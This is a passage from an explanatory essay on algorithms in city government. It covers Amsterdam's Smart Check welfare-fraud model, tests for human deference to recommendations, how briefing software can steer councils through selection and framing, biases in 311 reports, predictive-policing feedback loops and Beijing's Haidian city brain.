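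Green's conclusion is harsher than the Dutch experiments seem to warrant, but the experiments measured something different. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people follow machines more than they follow human experts. Green asks whether people improve the final decision, and an official who overrides the system at the wrong times can fail to do that without ever deferring to it. Green would shift the burden from the reviewer to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works before the public and its representatives approve the system.

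### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or, in some cases, turn up at the applicant's home. According to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, more than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases.

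Smart Check flagged applications as worth investigating. It didn't predict fraud specifically, and many of the errors it was meant to detect could be honest mistakes. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the cut-off as a risk score of 0.56. It draws on the model's code and on tests the city ran for the journalists. The city had chosen a type of model that lets people see how it calculates a score.

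The *Researchworthiness* entry in the city's public Algorithm Register states that there was no automated decision-making. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application merited investigation. If it did, a second employee investigated, and a third, in another department, made the final decision on the benefit. The city wrote instructions to guard against automation bias and trained its staff. Applications without a flag went through ordinary processing, although staff there could still refer one for investigation. A flagged application therefore had to pass through three people before it could be refused, but each of them was reviewing it because the model had selected it.

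Before putting the model into use, the city ran it on past applications and had investigators recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. It had decided to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7 per cent of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

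A different measure would have given the opposite result. The model flagged 53 per cent of non-Dutch applicants and 35 per cent of Dutch ones. Of those flagged, 33 per cent of the non-Dutch and 40 per cent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. Dutch applicants were therefore less likely to be wrongly flagged overall, but those who were flagged were more likely to have made no error. Testing could not determine which of these mattered more.

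The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data so that applications with real problems counted for less if they came from people with non-Western nationalities and for more if they came from people with Western ones. This removed most of the gap between the two groups. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

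The live pilot in 2023 covered nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. Bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than others. Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to a cut-off that was too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of applications. Raising the cut-off would have been easy, but nobody had a simple explanation for the reversed bias.

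Accounts of the pilot differ on whether manual screening continued alongside the model. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the manual screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no independent human judgement on the pilot's files and could not have measured how far its staff deferred to the model's flags.

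In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Project staff wanted about another year to improve the model, but they could not say for certain that it didn't discriminate. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* also notes political pressure. In March 2022 a council of welfare recipients and advocates had called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte. It then went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

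The three layers of review may well have protected individual applicants from wrong flags. But each employee saw one file at a time, so the reviews could hardly have revealed that women were getting more wrong flags, which the city discovered by counting. This is good evidence for Green's view that an institution has to examine the system as a whole, and it shows that an institution can do so and act on the result.

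### When following the system is reasonable

Deferring to a system is sometimes the best thing an official can do. Suppose a program is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and an official in 80 per cent, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree 26 times, with the program right in 18 and the official in 8. An official who can't tell which disagreements the program has got wrong will make fewer mistakes by always following it. New York's limits on overriding the Homebase scores rest on this reasoning.

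But if the official should always follow the program, the official's signature adds nothing, and a city that presents it as a safeguard is misleading its residents. It would be more honest for the city to say that the program decides, and to have staff hear appeals instead. The argument for deferring also depends on the program's accuracy in live use, and Amsterdam's pilot undid the reason that internal tests had given caseworkers to defer to Smart Check.

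An official who is less accurate than the program overall may still have information it lacks. For example, a caseworker who has just spoken to an applicant may know that a second address belongs to a sick parent. The official's signature is valuable in such cases if the official uses that information to decide when to overrule the program.

### Telling good advice from deference

Cities often record how many recommendations their staff override, but a low override rate does not by itself show that staff are rubber-stamping. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override 20, a rate of 2 per cent. In the first office, the system made 20 errors and the staff caught them all. In the second, the system made 100 errors, and the staff caught 10 of them and rejected 10 good recommendations.

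*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows the algorithm's recommendation with probability J and otherwise decides as they would have without it. If the judge's own decisions would match the algorithm's with probability a, the two agree with probability J + (1 − J)a. The agreement rate is therefore an upper limit on how often the judge defers to the algorithm, but it can't show how often the judge does so. An agreement rate of 96 per cent could come from a judge who ignores the algorithm but usually reaches the same decision (J = 0, a = 0.96), or from one who nearly always follows it (J = 0.9, a = 0.6).

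A city can separate the two by planting errors. It could add 40 files with recommendations it knows to be wrong to the ordinary workload, along with some it knows to be right, and count how many of each the staff reject. If they caught 30 of the 40 errors, the catch rate would be 75 per cent, give or take about 13 points. Given what the Dutch experiments found about stereotypes, some of the planted errors should match common stereotypes and others should contradict them. The city would also have to remove the test files before they affect a real applicant.

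In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a fault gave wrong risk scores to some of the calls that the child-welfare hotline was screening. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and evidently used it. The same paper cites earlier research in which time pressure increased overreliance and having to account for one's decisions reduced it, so a good result in one office may not hold in a busier one.

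The other useful test is to record an official's judgement before showing the advice, as the forecasting experiment did. For example, an official's first judgement might differ from the advice in 100 cases, and later checks might show that the advice was right in 60 of them. An official who switches to the advice in 54 of those 60 cases but in only 8 of the other 40 is telling good advice from bad. One who switches in 54 of the 60 and 36 of the 40 is accepting the advice nine times in ten, whether it is right or wrong.

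Writing down a judgement before seeing the recommendation takes time, and it may change behaviour, since people like to stay consistent with their earlier statements. A city would therefore do better to try it on a sample of files than on all of them. It should also repeat the test after a full launch. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* describes a model in which judges become more responsive to recommendations as they see more of them. If real officials behave that way, they will look more independent in a small pilot than they will be once every file comes with a score.

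## How selecting and framing information can settle a decision

Planting errors in the workload and recording an official's first judgement can both reveal deference to a recommendation, but neither helps much if the system making the recommendation also wrote the briefing behind that first judgement. Such a system can influence the result through selection, by choosing which facts, cases or options reach the official, and through framing, by presenting the same facts in a way that changes how people judge them. It can do this without recommending anything or having the authority to carry out decisions.

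In an invented example, a council will vote on whether to spend €20 million widening Mill Road. Software drafts the briefing from traffic counts, forecasts and residents' comments, and councillors are free to vote either way. Lami and Moroni (2026), in *Urban decision-making is not so much a matter of intelligence*, list four ways evaluation methods help a city's decision-makers: filtering information, structuring the problem, prioritising options and involving the public. They expect AI to help particularly with filtering, where most of the selection happens.

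### What the briefing measures, ranks and leaves out

The Mill Road forecast values the time drivers would save at €26 million. The scheme would cost €20 million, so its benefit-cost ratio is 1.3. Suppose extra noise and a harder walk to school would do €8 million worth of harm to residents, but nobody has put a price on either. Including them would reduce the net benefit to €18 million and the ratio to 0.9, so the scheme would no longer be worth its cost.

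Analyses omit such effects because, as Lami and Moroni explain, analysts can't quantify many environmental, health and safety effects, and the surveys used to price them are unreliable. People value a landmark much more highly when they price it alone than when they price it as part of a larger package. The research offers no clear principle for choosing between the two figures, so whoever designs the survey partly determines the price.

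Mill Road is on the agenda because it came near the top of a list of 40 possible schemes. If each scheme has a 30-page file, a councillor who reads a page in two minutes would need 40 hours to read them all, but only 80 minutes to read one-page summaries. Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload*, 2015). He also argued that a computer saves an organisation attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces (quoted in *Information and Attention*).

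A useful briefing system must leave things out. If it ranks 40 schemes and the council has time to discuss only the top five, the ranking in effect eliminates the other 35 without a vote. The system then has real authority over those schemes, even though councillors could formally ask for any file.

The summary of residents' comments can also settle a decision by leaving something out. Suppose 600 people wrote in, and 14 of them were wheelchair users who said they could not cross a wider road during one green light. A program set to report only themes that appear in at least 5 per cent of comments would omit this problem, which appears in 2.3 per cent. Every sentence in the summary could be true, and councillors would still have no reason to ask about the crossing.

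### Options that never reach the council

The briefing compares doing nothing, widening the road, and widening it with adaptive signals. Nobody modelled a bus lane, so a councillor who proposed one would have no figure to compare with the ratio of 1.3.

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, the political scientists Bachrach and Baratz (1963) used the term "nondecision-making" for limiting decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures. They criticised researchers who looked for power only where people were making decisions. Such a researcher, studying the Mill Road debate, would see councillors argue, amend and vote, but would miss that the bus lane had dropped out weeks earlier.

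Bachrach and Baratz's own definition of power doesn't fit briefing software, though. They say one party has power over another only if the two want different things and the second complies for fear of a penalty, and software that drafts briefings doesn't threaten anyone. Their idea of manipulation, which leaves the person affected with no choice of action, comes closer. It fits only in part, because the councillors can choose freely among the three options and lack a choice only about the bus lane.

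They also warn against inferring power from a record of agreement. A president who submits only the bills that Congress is likely to accept could have a perfect record without having power over Congress. A briefing program trained on past votes might likewise stop modelling bus lanes because the council had rejected two of them. Nearly everything it did model would then pass, and the high approval rate would partly reflect the council's influence on the program. After an election, a new council that wanted more buses would receive options chosen to suit the old one.

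### How uncertainty and wording change a choice

According to Lami and Moroni, a typical cost-benefit analysis gives one estimate for the costs and a wide range for the few benefits that analysts can price. Suppose the benefit-cost ratio for Mill Road could lie anywhere between 0.7 and 1.9, with every value equally likely. The briefing could give the midpoint, 1.3, which makes the scheme look sound, or the 25 per cent probability (0.3 ÷ 1.2) that the ratio is below 1, which makes it look risky. Both figures are accurate if the range is right. But people making decisions about infrastructure can usually list the possible outcomes without knowing their objective probabilities, so the 25 per cent depends on somebody's assumption that all the values are equally likely.

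Wording can change a choice even when the outcomes stay the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 could save 200 people for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students were given the same outcomes described as deaths. Either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option.

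Tversky and Kahneman attribute the reversal to people judging outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each further gain or loss counts for less than the one before, just as the difference between $10 and $20 feels larger than that between $110 and $120. Saving 200 lives for certain therefore seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while losing 400 for certain seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600.

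If Mill Road would otherwise cause 60 serious injuries over ten years, the briefing could describe a safety measure as preventing 20 of them or as leaving 40 people to be hurt. The second wording should make councillors more willing to gamble on an untested design that might prevent all 60 injuries or none. "The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice" (1981) reports this kind of shift among students answering hypothetical questions, and also among university faculty and physicians. Debate may help councillors, because an opponent can restate the figures the other way round, but the experiment didn't test what happens then.

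Presenting choices separately can also lead people to choose a worse combination. In the same article, 150 people made two choices side by side, one about gains and one about losses. Of these, 73 per cent picked a combination that amounted to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The least popular combination amounted to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better in either case. When another 86 people saw the combined figures, all of them chose the better option. A council that votes on roads and drainage using a separate page for each could make a similar mistake, and a page showing their combined effects might prevent it.

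### Steering a council that knows the rule

These effects can occur even when readers are careful. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed that a designer can steer a perfectly rational reader who knows exactly how the designer selects the information. In their example, a prosecutor chooses which investigations to run before a judge decides the case. The numbers in that example also work for a decision about roads.

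Suppose 30 of every 100 road schemes are worthwhile. The council thinks approving a bad scheme is as serious a mistake as rejecting a good one, so it approves any scheme that is at least 50% likely to be worthwhile. A system can tell good schemes from bad, and its designer wants as many approvals as possible. The system reports "favourable" for all 30 good schemes and for 30 of the 70 bad ones. It reports "unfavourable" for the other 40.

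The council knows this rule. When it sees "favourable", it works out the probability that the scheme is good by Bayes' theorem, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6 = 0.5

That just meets the council's standard, so it approves all 60.

| What the council learns | Schemes approved | Good schemes approved | Bad schemes approved | Correct decisions |
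|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| The system's label | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Which schemes are good | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

The council knows that 70 of every 100 schemes are bad, yet it approves 60. Because of the label, it approves 30 good schemes that it would otherwise have rejected, but also 30 bad ones. It therefore makes no more correct decisions than if it had rejected every scheme unread, and only the label's designer benefits.

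The method works because a vote has only two outcomes. The council's beliefs must still average 0.3, and they do, with 60 schemes at 0.5 and 40 at zero. But the council rejects a scheme at 0.3 just as firmly as at zero, so the designer loses nothing by truthfully identifying 40 bad schemes, and doing so makes the other 60 labels believable. If the system labelled even one more bad scheme favourable, the probability that a scheme with that label is good would fall to 30 ÷ 61, or 49 per cent, and a rational council would approve nothing. If the council had started at 0.5 or above, the designer would do best to supply no information.

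### A preference, a fixed rule and a single source

The calculation assumes that the designer wants approvals, as might a supplier who earns more from larger schemes or a department that has spent years planning them. But a designer with a preference doesn't always produce a selective report. Kamenica and Gentzkow also model a lobby that funds a study for a politician who can set a policy anywhere on a scale. The lobby does best by revealing everything if its ideal policy depends mostly on what is good for society, and by commissioning no study if its ideal policy depends mostly on its own target. A council choosing how much to spend may therefore be harder to steer with a slanted report than one voting yes or no.

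The designer must also fix the reporting rule before seeing the schemes, and stick to it. Otherwise the designer would label every bad scheme favourable, and a council that expected this would ignore the labels. Software meets this condition better than most human advisers do, because somebody enters the cut-off before any scheme arrives. It does so much less well if the supplier can update the program without notice, since the council no longer knows what "favourable" means.

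Dropping the fixed rule doesn't necessarily protect the council. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender runs tests in private and chooses which results to disclose to a reader who doesn't know how many tests there were. Under general conditions, the sender can still do as well as with a fixed rule, provided the disclosed results are genuine. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) also identifies conditions under which a sender who can withhold facts, but not fake them, gains nothing from a fixed rule. A rational council would still approve at most 60 schemes, but if councillors took every favourable label at face value, the designer could get all 100 through.

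The last condition is that the council has no other source of information. Suppose an independent engineer detects a third of the bad schemes and never faults a good one. The engineer would remove 10 of the 30 bad schemes labelled favourable, leaving 50 approvals and 80 correct decisions. But a designer who knew about the engineer could label 45 bad schemes favourable instead of 30. The engineer would catch 15, and approvals would return to 60. A second opinion therefore helps the council most when the designer can't plan around it. To keep approvals below 60 however the designer labelled the schemes, the engineer would have to detect more than four-sevenths of the bad ones.

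The council has a stronger defence if it can commit to a rule first. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that a reader who promises to choose the sender's least favourite outcome whenever any doubt remains can force the sender to reveal everything. No road forecast removes all doubt, but a council could announce that it will approve only schemes with at least a 75 per cent chance of being worthwhile. The designer could then label at most 10 bad schemes favourable alongside the 30 good ones, because 30 out of 40 is 75 per cent. The council would approve 40 schemes and make 90 correct decisions. But it would have to keep its promise and reject a scheme with a 60 per cent chance of being worthwhile, even when approving it looked sensible.

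### What a reader can infer from silence

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made a more hopeful argument in 1981 about a sender who can withhold facts but can't falsify them. Suppose a scheme's benefit-cost ratio is equally likely to be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2, and a supplier who wants the scheme to look good can either print the ratio or omit it.

If suppliers always omitted the ratio, the council would assume the average, 1.25. A supplier with a ratio of 1.5 or 2 would therefore do better to print it. The council would then know that an omitted ratio was either 0.5 or 1, and would assume 0.75. A supplier with a ratio of 1 would then do better to print it too, so an omitted ratio could only be 0.5. Economists call this unravelling, and it implies that a sceptical council needs no disclosure law.

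The argument depends on the council knowing that the supplier has the figure. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) credits a 1985 paper by Dye with showing that silence otherwise looks the same as ignorance. Suppose that, in 200 briefings, the system has no ratio for 100 schemes and 25 schemes at each of the four values. Suppliers with a ratio of 0.5 or 1 stay silent, so the council sees 150 briefings without a figure. The average ratio of those 150 schemes is (100 × 1.25 + 25 × 0.5 + 25 × 1) ÷ 150, or about 1.08. A supplier with a ratio of 1 now gains by staying silent, and a council that reasons correctly will still treat a scheme that would return half its cost as one that slightly more than pays for itself.

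Councils will often be unable to tell why a briefing leaves something out. If there is no noise forecast, it might be that nobody made one, that the program failed to find it or that somebody set the program to ignore it. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes the general problem that a sender can't prove it lacks evidence. An investment fund, for example, can hide poor returns by pretending to have a shorter trading record. Similarly, a city system could present four good years of traffic data as if no other data existed.

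A yes-or-no vote weakens the argument further. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unravelling can fail when a policymaker has only a few alternatives. If a ratio of 1.1 is enough to win the vote, a supplier with a ratio of 2 gains nothing by proving it, so a missing figure isn't necessarily a bad one. Even a supplier who mostly wants to inform may leave the reader poorly informed. In the model in *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022), the sender wants to inform, but even a small additional wish to persuade can greatly reduce how much the reader learns.

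Real readers are also less sceptical than the theory requires. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of the gaps. A council may wait ten years for feedback on whether a road was worth building, and by then most of its members will have changed.

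### Deliberate steering and badly chosen objectives

In *Nondecisions and Power*, Debnam (1975) objected that Bachrach and Baratz had failed to distinguish covert control from a more general bias in how a community works. Briefing systems require the same distinction, because a badly chosen objective can produce the same reports that a designer seeking covert control would want.

Suppose the transport department asks for a program that never misses a good road scheme, and sets no penalty for labelling bad ones favourably. Engineers lower the cut-off until all 30 good schemes get a favourable label, but 30 bad ones then get it too. This is the same rule as in the persuasion example, so the council approves the same 60 schemes, although nobody involved wanted more roads.

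A change in the council's standard might show which kind of steering produced the labels, which can't be determined from the labels alone. If the council began to require a 75 per cent chance that a scheme was good, a designer who wanted approvals would cut the number of bad schemes labelled favourable from 30 to 10. A program set to miss no good schemes would still label 30 bad ones favourable, and the council would reject all 60 schemes with that label, including the good ones. Contracts, payment terms and the history of the program's settings would be further evidence.

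The remedies differ too. A city can correct a bad objective by adding a penalty for false alarms, but if a supplier profits from approvals, the city should take away its control of the settings. Some cases will fall in between. For example, an accidental bias becomes deliberate steering if a department discovers that it favours the department's own schemes and leaves it alone.

### Human advisers select and frame too

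An officer who writes the Mill Road briefing by hand also chooses the measures, leaves out some of the comments and words the results, and may stand to advance their career through the scheme. Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people, and the sender in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example is a prosecutor. Since people also select and frame information, the fact that software does so is not in itself an argument against using it.

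Scale makes some difference, because one officer might write 40 briefings a year, while a program could draft all 2,000 that a city needs. If the program left out points raised in fewer than 5 per cent of comments, it would hide the concerns of small groups in every briefing. Lami and Moroni warn that planners who act on AI outputs without reflection risk "institutionalising error at machine speed". Mistakes can also be corrected faster, because changing one setting fixes every later briefing, while retraining a whole planning department takes longer.

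A shared model is the more serious change. Suppose the transport, finance and planning departments each review the scheme, and each misses a given flaw one time in five. If their errors are unrelated, all three will miss it 8 times in 1,000 (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all rely on the same model and it fails in the same way each time, they will all miss it 200 times in 1,000. Officers who trained together also share blind spots, so human reviewers would probably all miss it well over 8 times in 1,000. But a council that receives three supportive reports from one model may mistake them for three separate sources, although they count as only one in the persuasion model.

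Omissions can be easier to trace when software prepares the briefing. Councillors can question an officer about what a briefing left out, and the officer can lose their job for hiding it. But the officer may not remember discarding 14 comments, and their work can't be rerun exactly. A city that keeps the source files, the settings and the exact version of the program can check whether the system left something out or never had it. It can also lower the cut-off for comments from 5 per cent to 2 per cent, run the Mill Road briefing again and see whether the wheelchair users' comments appear. If the supplier's contract doesn't let the city keep those records, the council can't run these checks, and it has no officer to question instead.

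## Evidence from city data, forecasts and AI summaries

Before a fact reaches an official, someone records it, a program may use it in a forecast, and a person or program writes it up. Researchers have found that each step can sway a decision, but only some of their evidence comes from city governments. The work on raw data uses records from New York and Chicago, and the work on forecasts includes a platform in Beijing. Danish politicians took part in the experiments on presentation. The main study of feedback in policing uses a mathematical model and simulations. The tests of AI summaries and writing assistants used members of the public or students, so any effect on city officials has to be inferred.

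### Which problems residents report

New York's 311 service takes residents' complaints by phone, text and app, and receives over 3 million reports a year. Agencies use such reports to decide which potholes to inspect and, over the longer term, which streets to resurface. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few problems or many unreported ones. The two cases are hard to tell apart because unreported problems leave no record, and even the reports that exist don't record when a problem began.

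Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, avoided this problem by using duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen tree, the city knows it is there, and the number of other people who then report it shows how readily people in that area report things. The researchers calculate the average number of these further reports per day, from the first report until the city inspects the tree or starts work on it, or until a set period ends.

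Suppose ten trees fall in each of two neighbourhoods, Eastside and Westside, and the city observes each tree for ten days after its first report. That makes 100 days of observation per neighbourhood. Eastside residents make 50 further reports, or 0.5 per tree per day, and Westside residents make 25, or 0.25. If reports arrive at random but at a steady rate, the average wait for a first report is 1 divided by the rate, which is two days in Eastside and four in Westside. The calculation leaves out first reports because every tree in the city's records has one, so including them would make both neighbourhoods look quicker to report than they are.

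Under the same assumption, if a tree lies in the road for T days and the reporting rate is r, the chance that nobody reports it is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. For trees that neighbours clear after four days, this chance is 14 per cent in Eastside and 37 per cent in Westside. If 100 such trees fell in each neighbourhood, the city's map would show about 86 in Eastside and 63 in Westside.

Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method, which adjusts for the tree's condition and the risk it poses, to more than 100,000 reports to New York's parks department. They also analysed over 900,000 reports in Chicago, and checked the method against storms, when they knew roughly when the damage had happened. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. Even the averages for whole boroughs of New York differed by a factor of about two:

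| Problem with an average-sized street tree | Average delay before the first report, Manhattan | Average delay before the first report, Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

In New York, people reported problems faster in areas with denser populations, higher incomes, more college graduates and a larger share of white residents. The study doesn't establish which of these caused the difference, and some patterns differed in Chicago. Areas with slower reporting also tended to have lower voter turnout, so the residents whose problems are missing from the data may also have less influence on the councillors who could ask about them.

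Slow reporting by residents caused only part of the delay, and the city's own inspectors and crews also contributed. The city typically resolved the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days of their occurring in Manhattan, but within 14 days in Queens. In the Bronx, residents reported such problems quickly, but the city still took a long time to fix them.

Nobody in this study was following an AI system's advice, but a program that ranks repairs by the number or date of reports would treat differences in reporting as differences between trees. Liu and colleagues suggest ranking problems by the estimated date they began and sending inspectors to areas where people report slowly, without waiting for a report. The parks department was considering both. The study's method needs witnesses who report independently, so it works for a tree in the street but not for bedbugs in an apartment, where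 the people affected probably talk to one another.

### When a system's decisions produce its data

Residents can report a fallen tree wherever they live, but police mostly discover crimes where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a program that sends police to areas according to recorded crime and then learns from the crimes they find there. The model represents recorded crime as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each area. Each day the program draws a ball and sends an officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime, the program puts the ball back with another of the same colour.

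Suppose areas A and B have the same amount of crime, but the record starts with 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The program sends out 100 patrols, each with a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. On average, 60 patrols go to A and find 6 crimes, while 40 go to B and find 4. The record is now 66 to 44, still a 60–40 split. An official could take the new figures as confirmation that A has more crime. Chance will move the split by a few points, but nothing in the process pulls it back towards the correct 50–50.

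If the areas differ, the program overshoots. Say that a patrol has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime in A and a 20 per cent chance in B, so B should get two-thirds of the patrols. The record starts with 50 crimes in each area. B's record grows at twice the percentage rate of A's, because each patrol there finds twice as much:

| Crimes on record in A | Crimes on record in B | Share of patrols sent to B |
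|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 200 | 67% |
| 150 | 450 | 75% |
| 450 | 4,050 | 90% |

In the second row, the program reaches the correct share and then overshoots it. Ensign and colleagues prove that the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, even if the rates are as close as 10 and 11 per cent, but this can take an extremely long time. With those rates and an even start, A's record would have to grow about 3.5 billion times larger before B got 90 per cent of the patrols. A program that discards old records can shift patrols to one area much faster, and PredPol, the commercial policing software that the paper examines, learned only from a limited period. Even so, a city would probably notice an uncorrected starting bias, as in the 60–40 example, long before it noticed patrols concentrating in one of two similar areas.

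The proposed correction is to drop records in proportion to how often police visit an area. Suppose 90 patrols go to A and 10 to B, and each again has a 10 per cent chance of finding a crime. They find 9 crimes in A and 1 in B. The city then keeps each record from A with 10 per cent probability and each record from B with 90 per cent probability. On average it keeps 0.9 records from each area, matching their equal amounts of crime. The city can do this without access to the program's code, because it only filters the data going in.

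Ensign and colleagues tested the model on drug crime in Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, but based on estimates of actual drug use, the first should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols. When the simulated program learned only from crimes that police discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area. With the correction, it settled at about the right share.

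Residents' reports also reduce the error. If they count for half the data, the paper's formula puts the first area's share at about 60 per cent, only three percentage points too high. But this assumes that residents everywhere report crime at the rate it happens, and the threefold differences in New York's tree reports are a reason to doubt that. Ensign and colleagues accept that their correction might fail if reports don't reflect actual crime rates.

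The Oakland result comes from a simulation, so it can't show what any police force did. But the same mechanism applies outside policing. A housing department that sends inspectors where they found violations last year will find new violations mainly in those places.

### Forecasts in Haidian

Haidian is a district of Beijing with about 3 million people. Its city brain collects data from over 14,000 surveillance cameras and over 20,000 environmental sensors, according to Trinity College Dublin's summary of the study by Cugurullo and Xu. The system's predictions shape environmental risk management, traffic management and public security.

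The platform was much closer to a dashboard when it began. In 2020 China Daily's *AI helping Beijing become 'smarter'* described screens on which officials could check a construction site's permits, staff numbers and machines. The government planned screens on 48 topics, 15 of which were running. The newspaper is state-owned and had little reason to play the project down, but all its examples showed officials looking at information.

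Trinity College Dublin gives two examples of officials acting on predictions. When a natural disaster threatens, the district rapidly adopts policies to reinforce riverbanks and improve drainage. Police go to areas where the city brain predicts crime. The policing example is better evidence that predictions influence officials, because officers go to the specific places in the forecast. A district might reinforce a riverbank just because the river had flooded before.

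Neither example establishes whether the system has real authority, because neither shows how often officials disregard a forecast or whether one has made them abandon an existing plan. Cugurullo and Xu also describe the project as "under development", so its influence may have changed since they studied it. A companion article, *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence in Anticipatory Urban Governance* (Xu, Cugurullo and colleagues, 2025), combines research on a Beijing city brain with a database of Chinese cities' policy texts on urban AI. Policy texts are good evidence of what governments intend, but weaker evidence of how their officials behave.

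Trinity College Dublin reports that the system's predictions are 60 to 90 per cent accurate, but it doesn't define accuracy. The figure could be the share of all predictions that were right, the share of real incidents that the system predicted, or the share of its alarms that proved correct, and these can differ widely for the same system. UN-Habitat (2020), the United Nations agency for cities, had already listed the accuracy of modelling results among the challenges facing city brains.

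Suppose a system covers 10,000 street blocks, and 100 of them will have an incident tonight. The system is right for 90 per cent of the blocks that will have an incident and 90 per cent of those that won't. It raises an alarm for 90 of the 100 blocks with an incident, but also for 990 of the 9,900 without one. Only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8 per cent, are true. A system that never raised an alarm would be useless, yet it would be right for 99 per cent of the blocks.

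The share of true alarms depends heavily on how common incidents are:

| Blocks that will have an incident | True alarms if the system is right 60% of the time | True alarms if it is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 14.3% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 60% | 90% |

A single accuracy figure for all three of Haidian's areas of use would not be very informative, because forecasts of rush-hour traffic jams might belong in the bottom row and forecasts of burglaries in the top row. If the 60 to 90 per cent is instead the share of alarms that proved correct, the system would be remarkably good at predicting rare events.

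Even an alarm that is right 8 per cent of the time can be useful, since it is eight times better than picking blocks at random. A city could reasonably inspect twelve drains to find one that is about to flood. Sending police to twelve blocks is different, because people in eleven of them face unwarranted suspicion. Cugurullo warns, in Trinity's summary, that any error in predictive policing means that police will target an innocent person, but this does not apply when the error is failing to predict a crime. Where crime is rare, however, far more than 40 per cent of the alarms could be false, so the danger may be greater than the accuracy range suggests.

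Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If a patrol deters a burglar, the forecast will look wrong even though it was correct. A wrong forecast will also seem accurate if officers find a minor offence only because they were sent to look. Recording that offence will then lead the program to pick the same block again. A city could avoid this by withholding a random sample of forecasts from the people who would act on them and recording what happens. This would be easy to justify for traffic forecasts but very hard for flood forecasts.

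### How politicians read what officials give them

In experiments with Danish councillors, Blom-Hansen, Baekgaard and Serritzlew (2021) found that the way officials present information affects politicians' preferences. The participants hold the same kind of office as the people who would vote on the Mill Road scheme, so the result is more relevant to a council than Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with students. The experiments did not test information from software, but councillors would probably respond in much the same way to a program's wording, particularly if the briefing carries an officer's name. Researchers have also rarely tested whether the order of information affects politicians' choices, and any program that ranks options sets that order.

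However, politicians' existing attitudes can bias how they interpret evidence. *Role of evidence in politics* reports this bias in randomised survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. The researchers had expected more evidence to weaken the bias, but it made the bias stronger. This may be because a longer list of facts gives readers more material to support the views they already hold.

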